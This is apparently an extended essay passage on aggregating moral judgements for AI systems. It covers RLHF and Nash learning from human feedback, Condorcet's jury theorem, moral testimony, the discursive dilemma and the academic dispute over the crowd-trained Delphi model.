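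People can also vote on propositions instead of ranking options, but the majority's judgements may then contradict one another. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma. In another proposal, ratings based on different moral principles take the place of people's votes. Each annotator would have to justify her ranking of answers by saying how well they satisfy each principle on a fixed list. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately and then to combine the ratings. Unlike the other proposals, this one would record some of the annotators' reasons.

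### From rewards to answers

A ranking of answers does not determine how often a chatbot gives each of them. Under the standard RLHF objective, if training worked perfectly,

new probability of an answer ∝ its original probability × exp(β × reward),

where β controls how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Take the three answers about the novel, and suppose that the chatbot originally gave each of them a third of the time. With β at 1, it would now give the tactful answer about 55 per cent of the time, the plain one 33 per cent and the white lie 12 per cent. With β at 5, it would give the tactful answer about 93 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model. Here it would hide from users that most of the annotators preferred a different answer.

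Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use rewards. It trains the chatbot directly on the shares of people who prefer one answer to another, aiming for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head comparison. If there is no limit on how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour, the method always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. The chatbot would therefore tell the brother to speak plainly, and it would choose the best answer in the example with average values of 6, 2.8 and 2. According to Halpern and colleagues, Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee for users' average welfare.

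With Conitzer's 23 voters, no single answer beats all the others. The only random mixture that nothing beats gives answer A three times in eleven, B seven times and C once. Two people who asked the same moral question could then get different advice. Conitzer and colleagues suggest this may be fairer than always giving the same answer to a controversial question, since any one answer is likely to leave out something that matters to one side. But someone deciding whether to lie to his sister might reasonably prefer to hear the considerations on both sides.

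## What the agreement of many people can show

An aggregation rule can treat everyone fairly and still give the wrong answer. Anyone who offers a majority's verdict as evidence that an act is wrong, and not just as a fair way to end an argument, needs a reason to think majorities tend to be right. The best-known reason is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. His jurors are trying to find out the truth, unlike Devlin's twelve, who were supposed to show what their society condemns.

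### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than a half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

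With three voters and p at 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. In general,

P(the majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

| Number of voters | Majority right if p is 0.6 | Majority right if p is 0.4 |
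|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. The more tosses there are, the more likely the favoured side is to come up more than half the time, whichever side that is.

Anyone who knows the exact count can draw a stronger conclusion. If people are right 60 per cent of the time whether or not the act is wrong, each vote of "wrong" multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote of "acceptable" divides them by 1.5. A vote of 6 to 5 is therefore no stronger evidence than one person's verdict, but a vote of 61 to 40 multiplies the odds by about 5,000. If 600 people in a survey of 1,000 condemned the brother's lie, their answers and those of the other 400 would together multiply the odds by about 10³⁵. A 60 to 40 split in a survey should not make anyone that sure of anything in ethics,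 so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong for surveys of this kind.

### Whether there is a right answer

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. If calling a lie wrong only expresses distaste for it, there is no objectively correct answer for voters to find.

However, the assumption requires only that the correct answer be independent of the vote itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the moral facts need not be universal or independent of human beings. A constructivist, who thinks that people in some sense make moral truths, could use the theorem as long as their society had made those truths before the vote. If the majority's vote made an act wrong, the majority could never be mistaken, but its verdict would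 not be evidence of anything beyond itself.

In practice, an unclear question may be a bigger problem than metaphysics. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would serve the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and these questions have different correct answers. Annotators who call the brother's lie "wrong" may mean that it was dishonest, unkind or unwise.

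Annotators may also be answering by their own standards. Some jury theorems apply to voters who each judge something about themselves, such as which policy is in their own interest. Under assumptions much like Condorcet's, the majority then tends to choose the policy that is in most voters' interests. By the same reasoning, if each annotator reports what is wrong by her own standards, the majority verdict will tend to show what is wrong by most annotators' standards, which is a descriptive claim.

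### Whether people beat chance

The most common modern version of the theorem assumes that people are more likely to be right than wrong whichever answer is correct. They must usually recognise both acceptable acts and wrong ones, not just be right more than half the time overall.

In the population described earlier, made up half of careful judges and half of people who repeat what their parents told them, 85 per cent will say "wrong" when an act is wrong, and 55 per cent will still say it when the act is acceptable. The majority in a group of 101 people drawn from this population would condemn a wrong act almost every time and an acceptable one about 84 per cent of the time. A majority verdict of "wrong" is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the act is wrong as if it is not. For a single person picked at random, the ratio is about 1.5, so the majority's "wrong" is weaker evidence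 than that one person's.

The vote count would be excellent evidence. Someone who knew how this population behaves could easily tell 85 votes in a hundred from 55, but a dataset that keeps only the majority label does not show the difference.

When a question has three or more possible answers, people do not need to be right as often for the group to be right. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular answer in a large enough group will almost certainly be correct if each person is likelier to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If 40 per cent of people would correctly call an act discretionary, 30 per cent would call it good and 30 per cent would call it bad, the most popular answer in a large crowd would be correct even though most of its members would be wrong.

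People also differ in ability. Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, a majority of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time, so the first judge would do better alone. The best rule for independent judges gives each vote a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. Under this rule, the first judge's vote outweighs the other two together, and anyone who does worse than chance gets a negative weight.

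To use these weights, we have to know how good each judge is. We can check weather forecasts against the weather, but to check moral judgements we would first have to decide which verdicts were correct. David Estlund, a political philosopher, accepts that some citizens are more competent than others but argues that nobody can identify the more competent ones beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded from voting could rightly object. A dataset's builders don't owe annotators a vote as a state owes its citizens one, but they have the same difficulty identifying the best judges.

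### A prejudice shared by a majority

Someone who knew nothing about a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time by guessing. People do consistently worse only if something pushes them towards the wrong answer, and a common prejudice can do this to millions of them at once.

In 1958, 4 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriages between black and white people. In 2021, 94 per cent did. If we applied Condorcet's assumptions to each poll, we would conclude that such marriages were almost certainly wrong in 1958 and almost certainly acceptable in 2021. Unless the morality of these marriages changed between the polls, one of the majorities was mistaken, and the theorem's assumptions did not hold for that poll.

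So many people could make the same mistake in 1958 because their answers to Gallup were not independent, even if none of them had ever met. Many states banned interracial marriage, and sixteen still did in 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down the bans. The Virginia judge who had sentenced Richard and Mildred Loving for marrying wrote that God had put the races on separate continents and so did not mean them to mix. Most white Americans had grown up with segregation and heard similar things from people they trusted.

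Votes can fail to be independent even when voters cannot influence one another. According to the encyclopedia entry, common causes make votes correlated even in a secret ballot. Voters may rely on the same evidence, have learned the same concepts, or be judging in the same noisy room. If one voter is wrong, the others are more likely to have been misled too.

Annotators working alone at home share many such causes. They read the same two sentences about the brother and his sister, which do not say whether she means to spend her savings on the book. If the right answer depends on that, a thousand annotators are no more able to find it than one. Additional readers offer more interpretations of the story but no new information about it, unlike doctors who each run a new test on a patient.

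Many of the people in the 1958 poll were not competent judges in Rawls's sense. They lacked sympathetic knowledge of the couples' interests, and some had an interest in keeping a higher status. A defender of majorities could fairly discount their judgements for these reasons, but would then be relying on Rawls's conditions rather than the number of people who agreed. Anyone applying those conditions in 1958 would probably have shared the prejudice. A researcher who measured competence by agreement with the rest of the group would have rated the 4 per cent as the worst judges.

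### Theorems that allow for common causes

In one of the simplest models of this dependence, each voter either copies an opinion leader or judges independently. Suppose that everyone who judges independently, including the leader, is right 60 per cent of the time. When the leader is wrong, a follower who copies her with probability c is right with probability 0.6 × (1 − c), which is less than a half if c is more than one in six. The majority of a very large crowd of such followers is then right only when the leader is, or 60 per cent of the time. This would be true of a very large congregation whose members each copied their preacher with probability one in five and otherwise judged for themselves.

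A more general approach is to assume independence only once we hold the common causes fixed. If we already know that all the witnesses are lying, for example, learning that one juror is mistaken doesn't change how likely the next juror is to be mistaken. Franz Dietrich pointed out a difficulty with this approach in 2008. To make independence plausible, we have to consider the common causes in detail, and in some of those situations, such as a trial with convincing liars, most people will do worse than chance. We can avoid that by describing the situation more vaguely, but then independence is no longer plausible.

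Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a theorem in 2013 that avoids this dilemma. It allows people to do worse than chance in some situations, as long as they tend to be competent. This means that their probability of being right exceeds a half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are still more reliable, but even an enormous group can be wrong. In the limit,

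P(the majority is right) = P(the situation favours the truth) + ½ × P(the situation is neutral).

For example, suppose that 70 per cent of the situations a group faces are favourable, and in these each person has a 75 per cent chance of being right. The other 30 per cent are misleading, and in these each person has a 25 per cent chance. Overall, each person is right 60 per cent of the time, as in Condorcet's case. But the majority in a group of 11 is right about 69 per cent of the time instead of 75, and no group, however large, has a majority that is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

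In both situations, a large crowd divides about three to one, in favour of the correct answer in one and the mistaken answer in the other. The size of the majority therefore cannot show which situation we are in. To find that out, we would need to know what led people to their verdicts.

Asking people who are subject to different influences would help more than asking more people from the same society. If three large societies were each misled 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, at least two of the three would be right 78 per cent of the time, whereas people from one society would be right at most 70 per cent of the time, however many were asked.

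Discussion affects both of Condorcet's assumptions about voters. It makes their votes less independent by exposing them to more of the same influences, but it can also make each of them a better judge by sharing facts and arguments that only a few knew. According to the encyclopedia entry, discussion usually improves people's judgements, though it can also spread misleading evidence. Discussion is compatible with the independence assumption of the 2013 theorem, which holds the common causes fixed, so the theorem gives no reason to stop annotators from talking to one another. However, their agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgements of the same quality.

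With these corrections, a majority's verdict can still be evidence that an act is wrong, provided that people are more often led towards the truth than away from it. The theorem assumes this condition and cannot prove it. Brandt's doubts about whether anyone's moral convictions deserve belief also apply just as much to the convictions of many people as to those of one person.

### Accepting moral testimony

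Suppose the assumptions do hold, and the brother learns, before he speaks to his sister, that most people would condemn the lie. Should he take their word that it would be wrong? If eleven other people judge independently, and each judges as well as he does, their majority is more likely to be right than he is.

Many philosophers nevertheless find it odd to rely on others in this way. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". In one often-discussed example from the paper, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Few people would object if she relied on the friend's answer to a factual question, such as whether fish feel pain.

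Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), argued that this is a problem for moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. People defer to experts about geography because experts are better placed to discover the facts. If moral facts exist and are just as hard to discover, some people should be better placed to discover them too, and deferring to those people should seem equally normal.

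One explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion to the oddity of deferring to a peer, who is in no better position to judge than oneself. This may explain Eleanor's case, but it does not extend easily to large groups, because Condorcet's theorem shows that many peers can together be more reliable than any one of them. Hills thinks that doubts about reliability are only part of the explanation, because someone who refuses to defer often thinks it is important to work out the answer herself, and doubts about moral judgement in general would apply to her own judgement too.

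### Knowing that and understanding why

Hills's own explanation is that testimony can give people moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Suppose that the lie was wrong because it took a decision away from the sister. A woman who understands this can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also conclude that the lie was wrong when told only that it took the decision away, and supply that reason when told only that the lie was wrong. She can draw such conclusions and supply such reasons in similar cases too, such as when a doctor hides a diagnosis from a patient.

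Someone who has only been told that the lie was wrong can do few of these things. He may know that he should not tell it, but he does not know what to say to the ninety-year-old novelist. Hills compares understanding to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by practice rather than by being told facts.

Hills thinks understanding matters for its own sake, as well as for helping people judge the next case. An action has moral worth if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right. In an example of Kant's, two shopkeepers give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other to protect his business, and only the first action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he is responding to another person's judgement instead of to whatever makes cheating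 wrong.

Julia Markovits disagrees. A doctor's recommendation gives a patient a good reason to take a medicine, even if he does not know how it works. Markovits argues that the right thing for people to do depends on their evidence, and that someone who acts on reliable moral advice can likewise be acting for the right reason. Hills answers that this view makes it hard to distinguish the adviser, who sees why the act is right, from the person who merely follows the advice.

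Robert Howell thinks the problem with accepting moral beliefs on someone's word is one of character. A virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, but a man who believes he should give to the needy because someone told him so may feel nothing for them. Hills replies that people who reach the same belief by intuition can be just as unmoved, and that accepting it from someone else could be the first step towards caring.

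Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that there is nothing wrong with moral testimony as such, and points to ordinary requests for advice. An engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to expect the richer set of parents to contribute more to the wedding. They know how the parents would react, so their question is about fairness. They don't trust their own judgement because it would suit them to think it fair. Other people ask for advice because a friend notices more than they do. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, which takes practice on many examples. Karen Jones had earlier described Peter, who opposed sexism but often failed to recognise it, and argued that he should have taken the word of the women he lived with.

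Sliwa argues that the usual examples seem odd for reasons other than testimony. In one, a man telephones a friend to ask whether to save a drowning child if it would ruin his suit. The example is disturbing because he needs to ask. In another, Eleanor asks about a subject on which thoughtful people disagree, so it is doubtful whether any friend is reliable about it. In other examples, people ask because they want somebody else to take responsibility for the decision.

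The two sides disagree less about evidence than they seem to. Hills accepts that testimony can transmit moral knowledge, and that people with poor judgement should sometimes rely on it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) agrees with her that understanding has a special value but denies that this makes it bad to accept testimony. Eleanor can believe what her friend tells her and go on thinking about why it might be true. The two sides still disagree about what understanding is. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* replaces the abilities Hills lists with a single ability to know right from wrong, partly because her list leaves out what people learn from their own experience. On that view, a woman like Carmita Wood could understand that she had been wronged, and understand it better than the official who questioned her, before she could explain it.

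On either view, learning that most people condemn a lie is a poor way to gain understanding. Delphi's "it's wrong" is also pure moral testimony, if it counts as testimony. Adding the reasons would help, but a group's verdict may not follow from the reasons most of its members accept.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose that three annotators, Ella, Femi and Grace, agree that an act is wrong if and only if it did harm and the person had no excuse. Each applies this rule to the brother's lie. Femi thinks the lie did harm but that the brother had an excuse, because his sister was ill and begged him for encouragement. Grace doesn't think the sister's illness excused him, but she doesn't see what harm he did.

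| | Did it do harm? | Was there no excuse? | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Femi | Yes | No | No |
| Grace | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three is consistent, but the majority judgements together contradict the rule they all accept. A majority holds that the lie did harm, a majority that there was no excuse, and a majority that it was not wrong. A dataset that kept only the last column would contain the label "not wrong" and would not show that each of the two conditions for calling the lie wrong had majority support.

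Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discovered the problem in courts, where judges may have to decide both whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call the general problem the discursive dilemma and give a starker example. Three workers will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so a majority accepts every condition, but all three vote against buying the device.

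### List and Pettit's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so while meeting some modest-looking requirements. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. The rule has to satisfy three conditions:

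1. Universal domain: it works for every combination of judgements that individually rational people could make.
2. Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgements.
3. Systematicity: the group's answer on each claim depends only on people's answers to that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The group's own judgements must also be rational. They must be complete (the group accepts each claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted). The theorem is that no rule meets all of these requirements.

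The example of the three annotators shows why. Two people accept that the lie did harm, two that there was no excuse and two that the lie was not wrong. Claims with equal numbers of supporters must get the same answer under anonymity and systematicity, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. It contradicts itself if it accepts them, and if it rejects them it must, by completeness, accept that the lie was wrong, which implies that the lie did harm, a claim it has rejected.

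For a larger odd-numbered group, we can add people in pairs, one who accepts both conditions and one who accepts neither, which keeps the three totals equal. In an even-numbered group, a similar arrangement gives "wrong" and "not wrong" the same number of supporters, so the group must accept both or neither. The result therefore covers rules that require two-thirds or unanimity as well as simple majorities. It resembles Arrow's theorem, but it is about logically connected judgements instead of rankings of options. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares the two.

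A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. If discussion brings people's views close enough together, the combinations of views that cause the problem may not arise, though nobody can guarantee this. The group could also let one person decide, which would mean giving up anonymity.

A group can also avoid contradicting itself by leaving some questions unanswered. If it votes on k claims, each together with its negation, and accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, its conclusions will always be consistent. With three claims, fewer than a third of the members reject any given claim that passes, so at least one person accepts all the claims that pass, and that person's views are consistent. With five annotators, each of the three claims would need four votes. ETHICS and *JETHICS* did something similar by leaving out divisive examples, but a system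 that has to advise the brother needs an answer even when people disagree.

### Voting on premises or on conclusions

List and Pettit think the most promising way out is often to give up systematicity. The group votes on certain claims, the premises, and derives the rest from the results. Ella, Femi and Grace would vote on harm and on excuses and conclude that the lie was wrong, though two of them think it was not. The alternative is to vote only on the conclusion.

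To compare the two methods, suppose that eleven people accept the annotators' rule. Each judges each premise correctly 70 per cent of the time, with all errors independent, and applies the rule without mistakes. The group then gets the right conclusion this often:

| The facts | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and no excuse, so the act is wrong | 85% | 47% |
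| Only one of the two conditions holds, so it is not wrong | 93% | 99% |
| Neither condition holds, so it is not wrong | 99% | Over 99% |

When an act is wrong, a person has to get both premises right to see this, which happens only 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A vote on the conclusion is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, and adding people makes it worse. Voting on the conclusion does slightly better at clearing innocent people, because anyone who rejects either premise votes to acquit. Which method is better depends partly on whether it is worse to excuse a wrong act or condemn an innocent one.

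Voting on the premises also gives the group a reason that supports its verdict. According to the encyclopedia entry, this can matter in itself, since a court should convict the right people on the right grounds. A vote on the conclusion can produce the correct verdict even when most voters are mistaken about the reasons for it.

But the comparison assumes that people judge premises better than conclusions. If people judge cruelty well but struggle to put their reasons into words, a vote on the conclusion might be more reliable. Hall's experiment is another reason for caution, because people who can argue for either side of a question may accept whatever premises support the verdict they think they gave.

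People also have to agree on which claims are the premises. List and Pettit note that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. Ella judges harm and excuses first and concludes that the lie was wrong. Someone else may start out certain that the lie was wrong and infer that there can't have been an excuse. Anna does not accept the rule, because she would condemn the lie even if it harmed nobody. If she votes "no harm", the group will count her answer as a reason to permit the lie.

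## The dispute over crowd-sourced ethics

Delphi went online on 14 October 2021, and people soon began posting its worst answers on social media. Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised it in detail in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that it is a mistake to train a model on crowd-sourced moral judgements without an ethical framework, however accurate the model becomes, and they did not think a better voting rule would have helped. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extended the criticism to similar systems. Jiang and colleagues responded in their 2022 paper. By then the philosopher Regina Rini had joined their team, which partly answered the complaint that computer scientists were writing about ethics on their own.

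### Opinions presented as judgements

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it predicts what people would say. Talat and colleagues argue that it cannot be purely descriptive. If the brother types in "telling my sister her dull novel is excellent" and Delphi returns "it's wrong", that answer is about what he ought to do. At best, the training data show that certain people would condemn the lie. Concluding from this that the lie is wrong requires a further premise, as Hume pointed out, and the training does not supply one.

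In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers in each country. The social scientists who run the survey do not endorse those answers, and Jiang and colleagues think we can read Delphi's output the same way. They do not offer the additional arguments needed to show that people should abide by it.

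But a survey reports who answered and how many of them agreed. Delphi's answer to the brother could have been that most of the American workers in its data would call the lie wrong. Instead, he asks about his own conduct and gets the answer "it's wrong". A notice on the website warned users not to take the answers as advice, though Jiang and colleagues concede that people might still treat such a system as a moral authority. Talat and colleagues go too far in claiming that giving an ethical judgement is normative in every context, since an interpreter who translates "it's wrong" isn't condemning anyone. But Delphi's users, unlike the interpreter's listeners, may not know whose opinion they are getting.

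The builders were not always clear about the distinction. In the first version of their paper, three of them marked the answers they considered approximately correct. One of these answers was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant, although medical researchers disagree about moderate amounts. "Correct" could mean that pregnant women should avoid coffee or that most people think they should, and only the second meaning would test how well the answer described people's opinions.

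### An ox and a jar of marbles

In 1907 Francis Galton described a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to average moral judgements in the same way, because moral questions have no single answer that anyone can verify. In parts of Europe most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those views. Jiang and colleagues use a similar comparison to defend averaging, without taking a side on whether moral facts exist. Many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar can average out near the true number, so someone who believes in moral facts may hope that many moral judgements will do the same. Someone who doesn't believe in them can treat the average as a first sketch of the morality that people have constructed.

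We know that the errors in guessing the ox's weight cancelled out only because somebody weighed it. Moral judgements have no comparable check, so the hope that their errors cancel out depends on the assumption, also made in Condorcet's theorem, that people tend towards the truth. But Talat and colleagues cannot say that there is nothing for a majority to be right about, because they think a majority can be mistaken. They believe that discrimination against Roma is unethical even where most people approve of it.

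*A Word on Machine Ethics* also objects that averaging moral judgements leaves out debate. People came to reject slavery partly by arguing about it, but someone who disagrees with Delphi has nobody to argue with. The paper calls this "populism without democracy", because the model appeals to a majority without letting anyone take part.

Talat and colleagues think it makes no sense to want diverse judgements in the training data of a system that gives verdicts, because such a system ought not to contradict itself, whereas a survey ought to record disagreement. Jiang and colleagues call this philosophically mistaken, since moral philosophers regularly start from conflicting judgements and wide reflective equilibrium is a method for reconciling them. Jiang and colleagues are right about the method, but Delphi does not use it. Delphi judged that practising the drums was okay at 12:00 and 12:15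 but rude at 12:30, and its training included no step at which anyone had to explain the difference or withdraw one of the answers.

### Judging from a line of text

Delphi's only information about a case is the text a user types. According to Talat and colleagues, relying on text alone can distort judgements as well as leave gaps in them. They cite an experiment by Kathryn Francis and colleagues, whose participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read about them than when they acted them out in virtual reality. The experiment does not show which response was better, and Singer would probably have trusted the readers more. Missing facts, such as what the sister plans to do with her savings, are a more serious problem.

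Jiang and colleagues answer this only indirectly. They show that Delphi's judgement often changes when a user adds details, and they list handling situations more complex than short snippets as one of the unsolved problems. But the user has to know which details matter and be willing to mention them. The brother wants to hear that the lie is acceptable, so he may leave out the savings. Unlike a friend, Delphi would not ask about them before answering.

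### Soy milk and salad

Delphi answered "it's bad" to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgement. It answered "you shouldn't" to "drinking coffee if you're Mormon", apparently because of a religious rule. Talat and colleagues object that Delphi's builders classed both answers as moral judgements. They add that "should" is ambiguous even in a simple question. "Should I do my homework?" can be about what I want, what will help me reach my goals or what the rules require, and they consider only the last an ethical question.

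In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues defend including manners and customs. They cite work in moral psychology according to which there is no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. This could justify including table manners, but not the soy milk, which breaks no convention.

A test in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) counts against the defence even for conventions. The test gave Delphi 16 short descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people had given such behaviour an average rating of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi classed 11 of the 16 as wrong and none as a matter of personal choice. Even if philosophers cannot say how morality differs from manners, ordinary people saw almost nothing wrong in these cases,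 so Delphi failed to describe what people think.

### Who answers for the verdict

We can ask an online worker to defend a judgement she wrote, but Delphi combines her judgements with other people's and, without her knowledge, applies the result to cases she has never heard of. Talat and colleagues conclude that nobody in particular holds the opinions in its output, so nobody has to answer for them. European law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions that affect them. If a bank or an employer built Delphi into such a system, a person who was turned down would have little to challenge except an output such as "it's bad", with no reasons attached.

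Jiang and colleagues reply that people, not algorithms, should decide whether and how to use a system like Delphi, and they support regulation to prevent misuse. In 2025 they wrote that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide everyday ethical decisions, and left others to debate whether a successor might be. They also ask whether models could explain their judgements, so that people could trace and contest a decision.

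This does not settle who would be responsible if somebody ignored their warnings. A law could make the bank responsible, as it can for a faulty credit score, so this gap in responsibility is not unique to moral models. But the customer would still need to know the grounds for the decision, which Dworkin demanded that officials give.

Talat and colleagues would rather have engineers build in specific safeguards, much as seat belts protect passengers without any ethical reasoning. This is good advice for many machines, but it helps less with a chatbot, because people will ask it moral questions, such as whether they may lie to their sisters, and its makers have to decide how it should respond.

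### Does Delphi follow Rawls?

Jiang and colleagues say that Rawls's 1951 paper foreshadowed their method, and in some respects it did. Rawls started from judgements about particular cases, did not ask for the reasons behind them, and expected individual quirks to cancel out over many judges. Critics who object to Delphi only because it learned from verdicts without reasons would have to object to Rawls's method too. The comparison is weaker on the conditions that Rawls set for judges and their judgements.

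| What Rawls required | What the crowd data contain | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with normal intelligence and knowledge of the world | Social Chemistry's workers passed a test and a review of their first rules | Partly |
| Judges who weigh reasons and allow for their own prejudices | No check | Unknown |
| Judges who understand all the interests in conflict | No check | Unknown |
| Judges with nothing to fear from the verdict | Workers judging strangers and invented characters | Yes |
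| Judges with nothing to gain from it | Workers with no part in the case | Yes |
| Real conflicts of an ordinary kind | Reddit posts and letters to an advice column, but also invented stories | Partly |
| Careful inquiry, with all sides heard | A few lines of text, often from one side | No |
| A feeling of certainty | No record | Unknown |
| Agreement among competent judges | Usually one writer per rule in Social Chemistry; divisive cases left out of ETHICS | Partly |
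| No conscious use of ethical principles | Workers for Moral Stories wrote actions to fit or break a given rule | Not always |

The entries marked "unknown" matter most. Rawls trusted judgements given without reasons because he had already chosen judges who look for reasons. An online worker may be just as careful, but the builders of Delphi could not tell careful workers from those hurrying to finish. They describe Rawls as presenting moral situations to "various people" and looking for patterns in the answers, but they omit that he selected the judges.

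Jiang and colleagues know that critics have questioned the competence of judges in earlier, smaller studies of this kind. They answer that such studies describe people's moral judgements reliably. That is a good answer for a description, since a survey of Americans should include careless Americans, but Rawls was looking for principles that people ought to use. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that he drew such conclusions, and say that doing so takes further arguments, which they do not attempt. His conditions were part of those arguments, so Jiang and colleagues cannot rely on his reasons for trusting the result.

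Delphi also leaves out the principles that Rawls wanted competent judges to criticise in open discussion. It generalises directly from old cases to new ones, using 11 billion numerical weights that people cannot debate the way they could debate a stated principle.

Jiang and colleagues explain Rawls's later work as a remedy for shared prejudice, in which principles of justice correct ordinary people's judgements. They present Delphi+ and DelphiHYBRID as steps in that direction. But Rawls's 1951 procedure already had safeguards against prejudice in the choice of judges and the final test of a principle. A researcher wanting to follow it more closely could start by screening the workers and giving them both sides of real disputes.

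### The outlook Delphi learned

Fraser and colleagues tried to infer from Delphi's judgements what moral principles it had learned. They rewrote three psychological questionnaires as statements and situations that it could judge. On one, it gave most weight to personal rights and freedoms, less to religious purity and least to community. On another, it ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. The third measures two parts of utilitarianism separately. Delphi agreed with every item endorsing equal concern for everybody's welfare, but with none endorsing harm to some people for the greater good.

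Psychologists have found similar priorities among young, liberal and highly educated Americans. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's judgements tend to reflect those of the people who supplied most of its data, and suggest that reducing diverse judgements to single labels hid the views of minorities. However, none of the datasets recorded workers' politics, so Fraser and colleagues inferred them from general studies showing that users of Mechanical Turk, the website where many of the workers found the job, lean towards the Democrats.

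Other results fit the conclusion less well. Delphi condemned all five disgusting but harmless acts in one set of stories, including a family eating their dog after a car had killed it. In the original study of these stories, people who based their morality on personal rights and harm were unlikely to condemn the acts. Delphi also accepted diverting the runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, even though it rejected every general statement in favour of such harm, and it rejected pushing the man off the footbridge. Most people give the same two answers about the trolley and the footbridge, whatever their politics.

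The wording of the tests also affected Delphi's results. At first Delphi agreed with every opinion in part of the second questionnaire, so the researchers measured how firmly it rejected mildly worded opposites, such as being "rarely" proud of one's country's history. Some of its apparent priorities may reflect difficulty with words like "rarely".

Even where the resemblance is real, we cannot tell how much of it comes from the annotators and how much from the ordinary text that Delphi's underlying language model was trained on earlier. Fraser and colleagues also tested a version that Delphi's builders had already updated to stop it giving racist and sexist answers, so the builders' own views may have influenced some of the results.

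### When developers overrule the crowd

An early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" when asked about "aborting a baby", but version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues point out that the new answer may be closer to the average American view. In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59 per cent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent thought it should be illegal, though whether abortion should be legal is a different question from whether it is right. Americans had not changed their minds between the two versions, but someone who knew only Delphi's answers might have thought they had.

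Thilo Hagendorff and David Danks point out that developers of such systems correct the crowd when they dislike its answers. This requires a standard from outside the data. If the crowd's verdicts were the only standard, a prejudice that most annotators shared would count as correct.

Jiang and colleagues are open about using outside standards. They included Social Bias Frames to reduce racism and sexism, chose the topics for Delphi+'s extra training, and tested both models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They note that the declaration leaves out the opinions of people who support slavery, and say that no system can represent every view at once.

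These decisions seem good, but they weaken one of the main arguments for learning from a crowd. The 2022 paper says that scientists should not impose their own principles on a moral system. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues still considered it an advantage that learning from examples minimises the influence of researchers' values, though they acknowledged that complete neutrality may be impossible. A developer who rejects the crowd's answer about homeless people's rights has made a moral judgement. To defend it, she would have to argue that homeless people have the same rights as everyone else, and the number of labels in the Norm Bank would not support that argument.

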